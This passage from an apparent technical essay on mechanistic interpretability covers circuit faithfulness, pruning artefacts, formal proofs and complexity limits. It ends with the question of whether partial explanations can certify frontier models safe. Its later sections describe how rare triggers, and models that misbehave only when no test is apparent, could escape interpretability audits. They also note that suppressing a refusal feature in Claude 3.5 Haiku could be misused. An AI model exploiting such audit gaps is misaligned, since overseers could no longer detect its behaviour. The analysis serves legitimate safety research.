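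The best evidence for faithfulness comes from testing a prediction of the circuit for closing nested lists. In that circuit, an attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the earlier text. If the model counts brackets this way, a longer list should dilute the signal and cause mistakes, and the full, unpruned model did fail on longer lists. Cancellation among omitted parts could give a circuit a good score on the original inputs, but it is much less likely to produce a correct prediction about new ones.

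Gao and colleagues acknowledge that circuit size is only a proxy for interpretability. They explained three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and some nodes have other meanings outside the task. Their sparse models are very inefficient to train and run, and the researchers had difficulty scaling them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable. They expect such models will probably never match the most capable ones.

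A later replication on models trained on simple stories raised doubts about the pruning step. It tested a nonsense version of a pronoun task, in which the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The model had never learned this rule, but pruning found a circuit that followed it more than 95% of the time, using about 30 nodes compared with about 10 for the real pronoun task. Pruning can therefore create a new behaviour from parts that the model uses for something else.

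Some circuits for real tasks also worked differently from the full model. In one, an attention head gave equal weight to every word, but the same head in the full model attended strongly to the name. In others, a node responded to different things in the circuit and the full model.

The most serious failure occurred on new inputs. The task was to choose between "him" and "her" for the first of two people, and pruning used only sentences in which the two had different genders. A circuit could succeed by detecting the second person's gender and choosing the opposite pronoun. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached a low loss, and many of those produced circuits that used this shortcut. These circuits got nearly every sentence wrong when both people had the same gender. The full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 0.81 on those sentences, so it can't have been using the shortcut.

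Normalisation may explain part of the problem. Pruning shrinks the residual stream, and the final normalisation layer scales it back up, which magnifies the few contributions that remain. Holding the scaling factors at their original values made the circuits much larger, and improved results on the new sentences in one model but worsened them in another.

This evidence doesn't apply directly to OpenAI's circuits, because the replication ablated nodes with zeros instead of averages after finding that zeros usually gave smaller circuits. With averages, the pronoun circuit would have needed about 100 nodes. Choosing the ablation that gives the smallest circuit also selects for a good score. One suggestion in discussion of the replication was to ablate random or adversarial subsets during pruning, as *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* does.

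### Different circuits for the same behaviour

Repeated searches for a behaviour's circuit often find different edges, though they should find roughly the same ones if the behaviour had only one circuit. Chen, Jin and colleagues ran ACDC on IOI several times with the same threshold, changing only the order in which it tested the heads within each layer. The circuits had 353 edges on average. Of the 608 edges that appeared in at least one circuit, only 174 appeared in all of them. Replacing the names in the prompts with other names also changed the circuit that edge attribution patching found, although the task was the same.

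Gradient-based scores seem generally unstable in this way. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Méloux and colleagues that found high variance in these scores across inputs. In another study, Méloux and colleagues listed every possible circuit in small networks that compute logical functions. Many different circuits made no errors, and the number of such circuits grew quickly with network size.

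Larger circuits can look more stable because they overlap more by chance. Seth and colleagues repeated their searches on three samples of prompts and found that the overlap between circuits was between 0.80 and 0.92, where 1 means identical. But they kept about 70% of the nodes, and two random selections of that size would overlap by about 0.54.

Chen, Jin and colleagues also searched for different circuits on purpose, by training one mask on GPT-2 and then another with a penalty for using the same edges. On IOI, the two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges. With all other edges set to zero, each circuit chose the right name every time. They shared only 96 edges, compared with about 46 for two random sets of the same sizes.

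Removing either circuit from the model reduced its accuracy to about 46%, slightly below chance, so both also pass the usual test of completeness. This result makes it less likely that they are independent mechanisms, because removing the first circuit leaves 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges in place, but the model still fails. Either both circuits depend on the edges they share, or the remaining edges outside the second circuit interfere with it.

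Across 20 such searches, only 11 edges appeared in every circuit. Chen, Jin and colleagues take this as evidence that the task has no single mechanism. But those 11 edges alone gave the right name more than 90% of the time, and a subset of three was 86.7% accurate. The three edges run from the input to the first MLP layer, from there to the value input of head L10H7, and from that head to the output.

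There is good reason to doubt that the three-edge circuit describes how GPT-2 does the task. Wang and colleagues classed L10H7 as a negative name mover, which normally makes the right answer less likely. The circuit has no edges into the head's query or key, so the head probably spreads its attention over the whole sentence. If the head lowers a name's logit each time the name appears, John's logit falls more than Mary's because John appears twice. The circuit would then get the right answer by a method that plays at most a small part in the full model.

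The three edges also show how single-edge tests can mislead. Removing any one of them from the full model left its accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%. A single-edge test based on accuracy would therefore discard all three.

When Chen, Jin and colleagues banned the three edges, they couldn't find an accurate circuit for IOI as a whole. They found accurate circuits after splitting the prompts by name order, and concluded that the edges aren't essential. However, the right answer is always the first name in one group and the second in the other. A circuit for either group could succeed by picking the name in that position, without detecting which name is repeated.

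Bayat Makou and colleagues drew a different conclusion from similar instability. They studied a copying task in which the model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then some other words, then A B C, and must continue with D. They ran ACDC on five Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, using common words in some searches and rarer words in others, and obtained 75 circuits. Circuits for rarer words were larger, and edges differed so much between word groups that the model might seem to have separate mechanisms for common and rare words.

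Testing each circuit on every group of words gave no reliable evidence that the circuits were specific to their groups. Edges that appeared only for rare words also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the edges shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers also swapped internal activations between groups and found them interchangeable.

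A negative result like this could mean that the tests were too weak. To check, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two rules, one for copying from the prompt and one for recalling a memorised answer. In six of these models, ablation confirmed that the rules used different components, and the tests detected the difference. The tests could still have missed a small specialisation in the Pythia models, or one limited to particular positions in the text.

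Some evaluations keep every outgoing edge of any node in the circuit, even edges that the search removed. The same study found that this raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the chosen edges, an effect of the kind Miller and colleagues had described.

Both studies found a small set of recurring edges that accounts for most of the circuits' performance. The results therefore fit a shared core plus interchangeable edges at least as well as they fit many separate mechanisms. In either case, a single search can't show that an omitted edge is irrelevant, because another search might include it.

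### Comparing a circuit with random ones

A faithfulness of 90% means little if most circuits of the same size do as well. Seth and colleagues found a circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) in Gemma-2 2B with a perfect score under corrupted activations, but in their comparison it scored only 1.2 times as high as a random circuit of the same size. In Llama 3.2 1B, the ratio was 7.2.

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues turned this comparison into a statistical test in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024). They draw random circuits and count how often the proposed circuit is more faithful, to test whether it beats a chosen share of them. If a circuit wins 29 out of 29 comparisons, they can conclude with 95% confidence that it beats more than 90% of random circuits. To conclude at the same confidence level that it beats more than 99%, they need 299 wins out of 299.

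The test is harder when the random circuits are larger. Even a random half of a model's edges recovers almost nothing, so a circuit with 1% of the edges can easily beat random circuits of its own size.

Shi and colleagues also propose three stricter tests:

- **Equivalence:** on a random prompt, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to score higher.
- **Independence:** once the circuit is removed, the remaining model's scores should have no statistical relationship to the full model's.
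- **Minimality:** removing any edge from the circuit should matter more than removing an edge from a random path added to it.

They applied these tests to two circuits built into models and four that researchers had found in trained transformers. The built-in circuits behaved as expected. Of the others, the induction circuit passed two of the three tests, and a circuit for completing Python documentation passed the minimality test. Removing a fifth of the edges from two circuits had little effect on how well they matched the model.

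Passing the strict tests is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a circuit passes each one unless the data show that it lacks the desired property. Using fewer prompts therefore makes a pass more likely. The comparison with random circuits, however, is harder to pass with too few samples.

The equivalence test can also miss large errors. A circuit that scores far above the model on half the prompts and far below it on the rest would pass, so the test result needs to be read alongside the scores on individual prompts.

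### Which checks to require and what they cost

The checks a circuit needs depend on what researchers claim about it. If they claim only that certain edges are enough to produce an answer, they should ablate exactly the edges they omitted, report scores for individual prompts without limiting them to 0–1, and try more than one kind of ablation. If they claim that the model doesn't use the omitted parts, they should also try random and adversarial ablations of those parts. To call a circuit the mechanism for a task, they should also repeat the search on new prompts and test each resulting circuit on the prompts used to find the others.

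The table gives rough compute times for GPT-2 small with 200 prompts on one H100. They are based on the speeds measured earlier and the assumption that one step of an adversarial search takes about as long as three ordinary runs.

| Check | What it can reveal | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|
| Three kinds of ablation | Dependence on the replacement value | 2 seconds |
| 100 random partial ablations | Common cases of cancellation | 1 minute |
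| Adversarial search, 20 steps | Rare but harmful combinations | Under 1 minute |
| 299 random circuits | A score that most circuits would reach | 3 minutes |
| Ten repeated searches | Edges that depend on the prompts or the run | 3.5 minutes (attribution patching) to 52 hours (ACDC) |

Most of these checks take far less time than an edge-by-edge search, so computation time doesn't justify omitting them on small models. If the time per run grows with the number of parameters, comparing a circuit with 299 random ones in Llama 3.1 8B would take a little over three hours. Adversarial search is harder to scale because it requires gradients for every omitted edge, which creates the same memory problem as training a mask.

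Repeated searches can take more compute than any other check. Bayat Makou and colleagues used about 736 GPU-hours for their 75 circuits, or roughly ten each. They suggest keeping only the edges that most runs select. This gives a more stable circuit but can remove interchangeable backups, since each run may pick a different one.

All these checks test only a small sample of the possible ablations and prompts, so guaranteeing that the omitted parts are harmless would require a formal proof. Passing the checks also doesn't show that a person understands the circuit. To show that, researchers need to predict how the full model will behave on new inputs or after an intervention, as Gao and colleagues did with long lists. Such a test takes little computation, but interpreting each circuit took Gao and colleagues about a day of a researcher's time, even though their circuits were unusually small.

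## Proving limits on what a truncated explanation leaves out

A proof that the parts a circuit omits are harmless must bound the difference between the circuit and the model on every input in some set. Researchers have proved such bounds for very small networks. The only comparable result for a language model the size of GPT-2 small is for a model rebuilt for the purpose.

### When an omission is harmless

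Let M(x) be the model's score for some dangerous behaviour on input x, let C(x) be the circuit's score, and let T be the level at which the behaviour becomes dangerous. Suppose that for every x in a set X,

|M(x) − C(x)| ≤ ε and C(x) < T − ε

Then M(x) ≤ C(x) + ε < T, so the model stays below the threshold on all of X. This holds whatever the omitted components do, as long as their combined effect never exceeds ε.

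For example, let T be 5, and suppose the circuit never scores above 3.8. If ε is 1, the model can't score above 4.8. If ε is 1.5, the limit is 5.3 and the argument fails, although the model may still be safe.

A bound on the average difference is much weaker. Suppose X contains a million inputs and the average difference is 0.01. The circuit and the model could agree exactly on 999,000 inputs and differ by 10 on the other 1,000, where the model might score 13.8. The average still limits the number of inputs on which the model reaches the threshold to 8,333, because the model must exceed the circuit by at least 1.2 to reach it. That limit may be acceptable if inputs arrive at random, but not if someone is searching for the harmful ones. The usual faithfulness score is weaker still, since differences in opposite directions can cancel.

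This argument is useful when X is too large to list, and both conditions then need a proof. If X is a list of prompts short enough to run, researchers can run the model on all of them instead.

### Verifying a circuit over a region of inputs

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove the first condition for circuits in small image-recognition networks. They start from three images and consider every image that differs from one of them by at most a small amount in each pixel. Their first guarantee is that, for all of these images, the circuit's logit for the correct class, computed with everything outside the circuit set to zero, stays within a tolerance δ of the full model's. Here δ corresponds to ε.

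The second guarantee covers interventions. The circuit receives one of the original images, while the omitted components take any activations that some image in the region could give them. A single image must produce all these activations together, so the set is narrower than in the adversarial ablation described earlier, where each omitted piece can vary separately. But a proof shows that no failures exist within the set, which a gradient search can't do even if it finds none.

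To check either guarantee, Hadad and colleagues join the model and the circuit into one network and use the solver α,β-CROWN. It calculates upper and lower bounds on the outputs and splits the problem into cases when the bounds are too loose. The circuit search removes one component at a time, much as ACDC does, but only if the solver proves that the guarantee still holds. Each query is limited to 45 seconds.

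The table compares these circuits with those the same search found when it checked only the three images. A filter is a small pattern detector that the network applies across the whole image.

| Task | Components in network | Kept, images only | Kept, with proof | Image-only circuits that held across the region | Time per proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19% | 10 minutes |
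| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 | 29.6 | 28% | 17 minutes |
| Animals and vehicles | 72 filters | 16.5 | 19.2 | 47% | 50 minutes |
| Steering a taxiing aircraft | 8 filters | 5.8 | 6.8 | 10% | 3 minutes |

Most circuits that matched the model on the test images failed on nearly identical images, and adding a few components prevented this. But the proofs cover only tiny changes to each image. When Hadad and colleagues allowed five times as much change per pixel in the digits, the proved circuits left out an average of only about 2 of the 31 neurons.

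For the digits, the circuit can also give a different answer from the model, because the guarantee only keeps the correct class's logit within δ = 2 of the model's. When the researchers instead required every logit to stay within 4 of the model's, the proved circuits kept 28 neurons. Under the second guarantee, the circuits for animals and vehicles kept 66 of 72 filters.

Combining the two guarantees can solve the problem of cancellation, in which adding a component to a good circuit makes it worse. Hadad and colleagues prove that this can't happen if the interventions cover at least the same region as the inputs and any two partial patterns of activation can occur together. Removing components one at a time then leaves a circuit from which no component or group of components can be removed. The second assumption is strong because the activations in a real network all depend on the same input.

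### Certifying that the search is stable

In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) offer a different guarantee, about the search for a circuit rather than the circuit's output. Their method deletes each example from the dataset with probability p, searches for a circuit using the remaining examples, and repeats this 1,000 times. It certifies a component as in the circuit if the results show that more than a share τ of such searches would include it, and as out if they show that more than that share would reject it. Otherwise, the method abstains and leaves the component out.

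The certificate covers up to r changes to the dataset, where each change adds, removes or replaces one example:

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

For images, the usual settings are τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6. The formula gives 1.17, so the certificate covers a single change. Covering more changes requires deleting more examples. The largest r that Anani and colleagues report is 59, which requires each search to delete more than 98.8% of the data.

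The theorem states, with 99.9% confidence, that no certified decision will change within this limit. The formula supports only the slightly weaker claim that most searches will still agree with the decision. Suppose every search selects a component, and someone then replaces one example with another that makes any search including it reject the component. With p = 0.6, 40% of searches include the new example, so the share selecting the component falls from 100% to 60%. That is still a majority, but it is below 95%, so the method would now abstain and drop the component. Components on which the method abstained have no guarantee, and a change to the data could bring them into the circuit.

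The certificate also gives no value for ε. A search that returned the same ten edges for every dataset would be perfectly stable, so all ten would be certified, even if they had nothing to do with the task.

Separate tests on GPT-2 small suggest that the stable edges are useful. With EAP-IG as the search method, the certified circuits matched the ordinary ones' accuracy with 58% fewer edges on IOI and 75% fewer on Greater-Than. The image results show why accuracy isn't enough to establish faithfulness. On one set of difficult photographs, the certified circuits were 94% accurate and the full model only 7%. Each circuit was for a single class and was tested only on images of that class, so a circuit that always output that class would have scored 100%.

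This method works on larger models because it doesn't require proving anything about the network's computation. The 1,000 searches can reuse the same stored calculations, so together they take about 2.4 times as long as one search.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

A third approach tests whether understanding a model makes it easier to prove that the model works. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 one-layer transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP, to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The explanation is that the head attends far more to larger numbers, then copies the number it attends to.

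The most direct way to prove a model's accuracy is to run it on all 16.8 million possible inputs. The explanation allows shorter proofs. For example, the researchers show that if the model is right on certain related sequences with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the original sequence, so they can check far fewer cases. The table shows how much computation some of their proofs take and the accuracy they guarantee.

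| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the full explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without one technique for tightening the bound | 2 million | 34.9% |

The models are equally accurate in every row, but the guarantee falls because a shorter proof has to assume the worst about anything the explanation leaves out. Gross and colleagues call this pessimal ablation. It sets an upper limit on the worst-case damage, while an adversarial search establishes a minimum.

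Proofs of the same length gave tighter bounds when the explanation was closer to what the model does. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a general way to judge explanations, since a good explanation should allow a short proof of a tight bound.

The main obstacle is that small errors add up. These models compute attention scores by multiplying several matrices. Replacing the final product with a much simpler matrix causes only a small error. But when Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, the limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the accuracy guarantee worthless.

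The earlier numerical example shows how this can invalidate a safety argument. Suppose an explanation omits 100 components, each of which moves the score up or down by 0.1. If the directions are independent, the total change is typically about 1, so a circuit score of 3.8 could mean a model score of about 4.8. In the worst case the total is 10, and the model could score 13.8. Depth makes this worse because later layers can amplify errors. If each layer can double an error it receives, an error of 0.1 can exceed 100 after ten more layers.

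The errors in a real model may never combine like this, but the proof has to show why they don't. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why the combined error stays small. If so, a better theorem prover wouldn't help much. They suggest replacing worst-case proofs with heuristic estimates of what typically happens. These estimates would be tighter, but they couldn't rule out large errors on rare inputs, which might be why someone wants a worst-case bound.

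Later work has extended compact proofs to other small networks. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) deals with the MLP in models that learn modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. It explains the MLP's neurons as together approximating an integral, which makes it possible to prove a limit on the model's error without checking every combination of inputs.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, study networks with one hidden layer that learn to combine two reorderings of five objects into one. They build an idealised network from their explanation and calculate how far its logit for the correct answer exceeds its next-highest logit. They then compare this margin with the largest difference between the idealised network's logits and the real one's, applying the ε argument to one input at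 a time.

This method guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks and ran three times as fast as testing all 14,400 inputs. For the other networks, a low guarantee could mean either that the explanation is wrong or that the proof is too loose. Wu and colleagues couldn't get a useful guarantee from either of two earlier explanations of the same kind of network, so the method can help choose between competing explanations.

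In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) reached the scale of GPT-2 small by changing the model. He trained a version with simpler attention and activation functions, removed its normalisation layers, replaced some attention heads with short programs, and adjusted how the model uses those programs' outputs. The resulting model contains a three-edge circuit that chooses between a single and a double closing quotation mark.

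A solver confirmed that the circuit gives the right answer on 1,280 prompts and that each edge is necessary on at least some of them. It also proved that the answer stays the same if every number in the circuit's final vector changes by up to 0.01. For two possible answers, this holds when

margin > ε · Σ |uᵢ − vᵢ|

where the margin is the difference between their logits, and u and v are the weights that turn the final vector into those logits. With a margin of 3 and a sum of 200, the answer is safe against changes smaller than 0.015 per number.

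Running the circuit on 1,280 prompts would have been enough to check its answers, so the proof adds most where it covers infinitely many small changes to the final vector. Somani says the result applies to the rebuilt model, not the original. On a very similar task with brackets, a circuit matched the correct answers exactly only when it included all 144 attention heads.

### Why the best circuit is hard to find

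Finding the smallest faithful circuit can be extremely difficult, even when no proof about the circuit's behaviour is required. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied circuit-finding problems for networks made only of MLP layers, with single neurons as nodes. Many of these problems are NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the network's size, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

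| Question | For one input | For all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a circuit of at most u neurons that gives the model's output? | NP-complete | Harder (Σ₂ᵖ-complete) |
| Can ablating at most u neurons change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Can patching at most k neurons produce a chosen output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Is there a set of at most k neurons that overlaps every faithful circuit? | NP-hard | NP-hard |
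| Does the output survive ablating any k neurons from a given set? | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
| Find a faithful circuit with at least one neuron known to be essential | Efficient | Unknown |

Solutions to NP-complete problems are easy to check. Anyone can test a proposed circuit on one input by running it, so the hard part is choosing among all the possible circuits. If a circuit has to match the model on every input, even checking it is hard. Adolfi and colleagues think this gap helps explain why circuits that look faithful on a dataset often fail elsewhere.

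The problem remains hard even when the network's depth is limited. Approximation doesn't solve it either, at least for the first four questions. Unless standard assumptions in computer science are false, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or one whose size is as close to the smallest as the researcher likes. Similar limits apply to algorithms that are allowed to fail occasionally. These limits don't by themselves rule out a looser guarantee, such as a circuit at most twice the smallest size.

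The question about ablating any k neurons formalizes the search for backups. It is manageable when the given set is small, since 20 neurons have about a million subsets, few enough to test in a small model. But a truncated circuit usually leaves out thousands of components.

The last question in the table is easy because only one neuron in the circuit has to be essential, and the rest may be unnecessary. A binary search can find such a circuit in a network of a million neurons with about 20 tests. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that ACDC often gives interesting results because it is well suited to finding circuits of this kind, even though it is unlikely to solve the harder problems.

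These results describe the worst case over all possible networks, and trained networks may have structure that makes the problems easier. Adolfi and colleagues doubt this, given how inconsistent current methods are, but they don't rule it out. Software for other NP-complete problems often works well in practice, and researchers can translate the single-input questions into a form it accepts. The results also mostly concern exact matches. Researchers don't yet know how much easier it would be to find a circuit that only approximately matches the output.

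A safety argument needs a circuit with a proven limit, ε, on what it leaves out, but the circuit doesn't have to be the smallest. Proving ε exactly is also NP-hard for common kinds of network, yet Hadad and colleagues resolved most of their queries with the verifier α,β-CROWN. Verification can therefore succeed on small networks despite being hard in the worst case, but that is no reason to expect it to succeed on large ones.

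Testing only inputs and outputs can require too many examples to be practical. *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization* (2026) studies how many correct answers are needed to be sure that a transformer computes a particular function rather than another that its architecture allows. For some functions, a manageable number is enough, but after adding one attention head and slightly widening the model, the same function can require exponentially many. This result applies to tests that ignore the weights, which is a reason to use methods that examine them, such as compact proofs.

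### How far the proofs are from frontier models

The table shows the largest network for each main approach. The first two parameter counts come from adding up the sizes of the layers.

| Work | Network | Parameters | What the proof covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross and colleagues | One-layer transformer | about 8,300 | Accuracy over all 16.8 million inputs |
| Hadad and colleagues | Traffic-sign classifier | about 273,000 | Difference between circuit and model near three images |
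| Anani and colleagues | GPT-2 small | 117 million | Stability of the search when the dataset changes |
| Somani | Rebuilt model at GPT-2 scale | roughly 120 million | A three-edge circuit on 1,280 prompts |

Only the first two proofs bound what the unexplained parts of an unmodified network can do. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) reported in August that both lines of work were still confined to small models because the techniques are hard to scale to modern transformers.

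Companies don't publish the sizes of their frontier models, but Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, is already about 256,000 times as large as the traffic-sign classifier. According to Hadad and colleagues, the best solvers can handle some networks with millions of parameters, but transformers remain a major challenge.

Language models are hard to write proofs about not only because of their size but also because they have so many possible inputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible 100-token prompts, so checking every one is impossible. Covering a small region around each of a few prompts wouldn't help much either, because changing one word usually moves the model's input well outside any such region, whereas an image stays valid when a pixel changes slightly. A useful proof for a language model would have to cover a large set of different prompts at once,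 as Gross and colleagues did for a single-layer model that takes four numbers as input.

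## What partial explanations can show about the safety of frontier models

Without a proven limit on what a circuit leaves out, a circuit-based argument that a frontier model is safe relies on explanations with unknown gaps. A gap barely weakens the claim that one mechanism contributed to one answer, but it can invalidate the claim that a model contains no dangerous mechanism, because the omitted part could contain one.

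### Four claims and the evidence they need

Suppose a coding assistant tells a user that a program with an obvious flaw is secure. Researchers build an attribution graph for the answer, prune it, and find a feature that seems to represent a user who wants reassurance. They might then make any of four claims.

| Claim | Test | What an omitted part can do |
|---|---|---|
| The feature contributed to this answer | Switch it off on this prompt in the original model | Contribute as well, which leaves the claim true |
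| It generally causes false reassurance | Repeat the test on a fair sample of such prompts | Cause the behaviour on other prompts |
| Suppressing it reduces false reassurance | Suppress it on new prompts and check for side effects | Take over when the feature is off |
| The model has no mechanism for deceiving users | Show that everything omitted is harmless on every relevant prompt | Make the claim false |

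A partial explanation can most easily support a claim about a single answer. If turning the feature off makes the assistant mention the flaw, the feature contributed to the omission, even if pruning removed 300 others that also did. The main risk is mislabeling the feature, which might respond to polite wording in general. If the assistant still omits the flaw, the result is harder to interpret, because other parts of the model may have compensated for the missing feature.

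To learn whether the feature does this generally, researchers need to test a fair sample of prompts. If they pick 300 relevant prompts at random and find the mechanism at work on all of them, they can be 95% confident that it operates on at least 99% of such prompts. A pattern found without a fair sample may not carry over to other prompts. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) recounts how researchers in 2021 found a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to encode one simple concept, but the pattern disappeared on a different dataset. The animacy circuits that Punzo and colleagues found also failed on new sentences.

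Readable graphs are also a biased sample. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a March 2025 collection of case studies on Claude 3.5 Haiku in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, reports that the graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried. If a team graphs 400 prompts and gets 100 clear graphs that all show the same mechanism, that mechanism could operate on anywhere from 25% to 100% of the prompts. The clear cases probably aren't typical, because graphs are least informative when attention or reconstruction error accounts for most of the computation.

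Researchers hardly need an explanation to claim that suppressing a feature changes a model's behaviour, because they can test this directly by suppressing it. They do need to compare the effect with that of random changes of the same size and check what else the intervention altered. Even a successful intervention doesn't prove that the model normally uses the feature, since a large enough change can produce a behaviour through a mechanism the model never uses on its own.

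### Why finding nothing is weak evidence

A company about to release a model would most like to claim that it contains no dangerous mechanism. The argument from truncated explanations is that researchers examined many prompts and found no such mechanism, so there isn't one. This conclusion is safe only if a dangerous mechanism would have passed through every stage of the search:

1. At least one of the prompts would have activated it.
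2. The graph would have represented it, instead of hiding it in error nodes or fixed attention weights.
3. Pruning would have kept it.
4. The person or AI reading the graph would have recognised it.

Rare triggers undermine the argument at the start. Suppose 1 prompt in 100,000 triggers a harmful behaviour. The chance that n random test prompts include at least one trigger is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)ⁿ

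If a model produces a behaviour on one in 100,000 prompts, a sample of 1,000 prompts has about a 1% chance of including at least one case. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 300,000 prompts. A service that handles ten million prompts a day would produce the behaviour about 100 times a day.

Graphs don't help with this problem if the behaviour is visible in the model's output. Running the model on 300,000 prompts and checking the answers is much easier than building 300,000 graphs. At a minute per graph, building them would take 5,000 hours on one processor. If a person needed two hours to read each graph, reading them all would take about 300 working years.

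Looking inside the model helps if the mechanism is visible more often than it causes harm. Suppose the model misbehaves after a particular phrase, and the feature that detects the phrase also activates weakly on similar phrases, which appear in 1 prompt in 1,000. About 3,000 random prompts would then give a 95% chance of seeing at least one weak activation, compared with about 300,000 to see the behaviour itself. But the feature's threshold may be high enough to keep it at zero on every prompt without the trigger phrase. Then no graph of those prompts would include it.

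Researchers can also choose prompts that they think are likely to trigger misbehaviour. If this raises the trigger rate to 1 in 100, at least one of 1,000 prompts is almost certain to trigger it. But it is hard to guess which prompts to try. And if a model misbehaves only when it detects no signs of a test, more test prompts of the same kind won't help, because the model may detect such signs in all of them.

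The later stages lower the chance of detection further. Suppose the graph represents an active mechanism 80% of the time, pruning keeps it 70% of the time, and a reader recognises it 90% of the time. These figures are invented, but they are generous for a complicated mechanism. If the chances multiply, a search of 1,000 random prompts would find the mechanism about 0.5% of the time. Someone who initially thought there was a 10% chance that the model had such a mechanism should still put the chance at 9.95% after finding nothing. If the researchers knew the trigger and included it in the prompts, the chance of detection would rise to about 50%, and finding nothing would lower the 10% estimate to about 5%.

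A proven margin ε on the omitted parts would make sampling unnecessary, but existing proofs cover only tiny networks. Researchers could also avoid sampling by examining the weights directly, because they can inspect a neuron without knowing what prompt activates it. But they would then have to account for every neuron and for what groups of neurons do together.

Positive findings are stronger evidence than negative ones because researchers can check them. If a graph suggests that a model is deceiving a user, they can intervene on the features involved, vary the prompt and see whether the explanation holds. If the graph misses a mechanism, they have nothing to check. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, is similarly optimistic that interpretability can "*demonstrate* misalignment, but failure to do so tells us little" (quoted in Henry 2026, *Whatever the Odds*).

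### How Claude 3.5 Haiku gives wrong answers under harm pressure

A study in Anthropic's November 2025 *Circuits Updates* shows how much a partial explanation can establish about a safety-related behaviour. The researchers wrote 129 two-option multiple-choice questions, and Haiku answered all of them correctly. When a statement before each question suggested that the user would do something harmful with the answer, Haiku's accuracy fell to 48.1%, or 62 questions. The researchers call this effect harm pressure.

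An accuracy near 50% on two-option questions could mean that Haiku was choosing almost at random, or that it deliberately withheld the answer to about half the questions and answered the rest normally. The score doesn't distinguish between these cases, so the researchers looked inside the model to test three explanations.

The researchers first tested whether the harmful context made the model treat the wrong option as true. Haiku has "correct answer" features that are normally active on the right option. In the harmful context, these features were weaker overall but still more active on the right option in 93% of cases. If their label is accurate, the model usually still represented which answer was correct. The researchers did not explain the other 7%.

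In ordinary multiple-choice questions, certain attention heads attend to the correct option and carry its letter forward. Under harm pressure, these heads often attended to the wrong option instead, so the error arose before a later layer could have reversed a correct choice.

The remaining explanation was that something interfered with attention. The researchers split the match between queries and keys into pairs of features, which ordinary attribution graphs don't do. Normally, a feature in the query for needing to answer a multiple-choice question combines with "correct answer" features in the keys to increase attention to the right option. Under harm pressure, a "refuse and redirect" feature in the query also combines with harm-detection features in the keys to reduce that attention.

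This can change the answer. Suppose, for example, that the right option normally gets an attention score of 4 and the wrong one gets 1. After the usual conversion into weights, the head puts 95% of its attention on the right option. If the harm-related pair subtracts 3.5 from the right option's score, that score falls to 0.5 and the option's share of attention falls to 38%. The head then mostly carries forward the wrong letter, even though the features that identify the right answer are still active.

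The researchers compared the interaction between harm detection and "refuse and redirect" with the interactions of 1,000 random pairs of features in one of these heads. It was 3.4 standard deviations below the average. "Refuse and redirect" had almost no direct interaction with the "correct answer" features. Harm-related content therefore probably draws attention away from an option without suppressing the model's representation of that option as correct.

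The researchers then suppressed "refuse and redirect", and accuracy rose to 93%, or 120 questions, a net recovery of 58 of the 67 answers lost under harm pressure. Suppressing the feature only in the queries of some middle-layer attention heads gave the same result. This narrower test supports the claim that attention is an important route, whereas suppressing a refusal feature throughout the model might have restored the answers by making the model generally more compliant.

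Interventions on harm detection worked less well. Suppressing the harm-detection feature on the correct option did not consistently restore the answer. Strengthening it on the wrong option raised accuracy to 81% but required changing more layers, including earlier ones. Harm detection may be spread over many features, so suppressing one leaves others in place. The dictionary's reconstruction error also interacted with "refuse and redirect" in ways the researchers had not worked out.

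The study therefore gives strong evidence that changing one feature changes Haiku's behaviour on these questions. It also gives good evidence about how the feature contributes, though Anthropic presents the work as preliminary. Only early signs from two other situations suggest that the mechanism is general. When a user lists medical symptoms, the model usually declines to diagnose and suggests a doctor. A related feature interacts with "refuse and redirect" in a similar way there. The researchers found a similar pattern when a user asked for a fake invoice and the model offered a template for a legitimate one.

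These findings don't require a complete account of refusal. The nine questions the model still got wrong may involve another mechanism, and the study can't rule out other ways of withholding answers. It also doesn't establish how the mechanism arose. Before Anthropic trained it to act as an assistant, the base model got every question right even under harm pressure. Later training may have created the mechanism or put an existing one to new use. The finding could also be misused, since anyone able to suppress the feature could get correct answers after stating a harmful purpose.

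### What laboratories have cited as evidence

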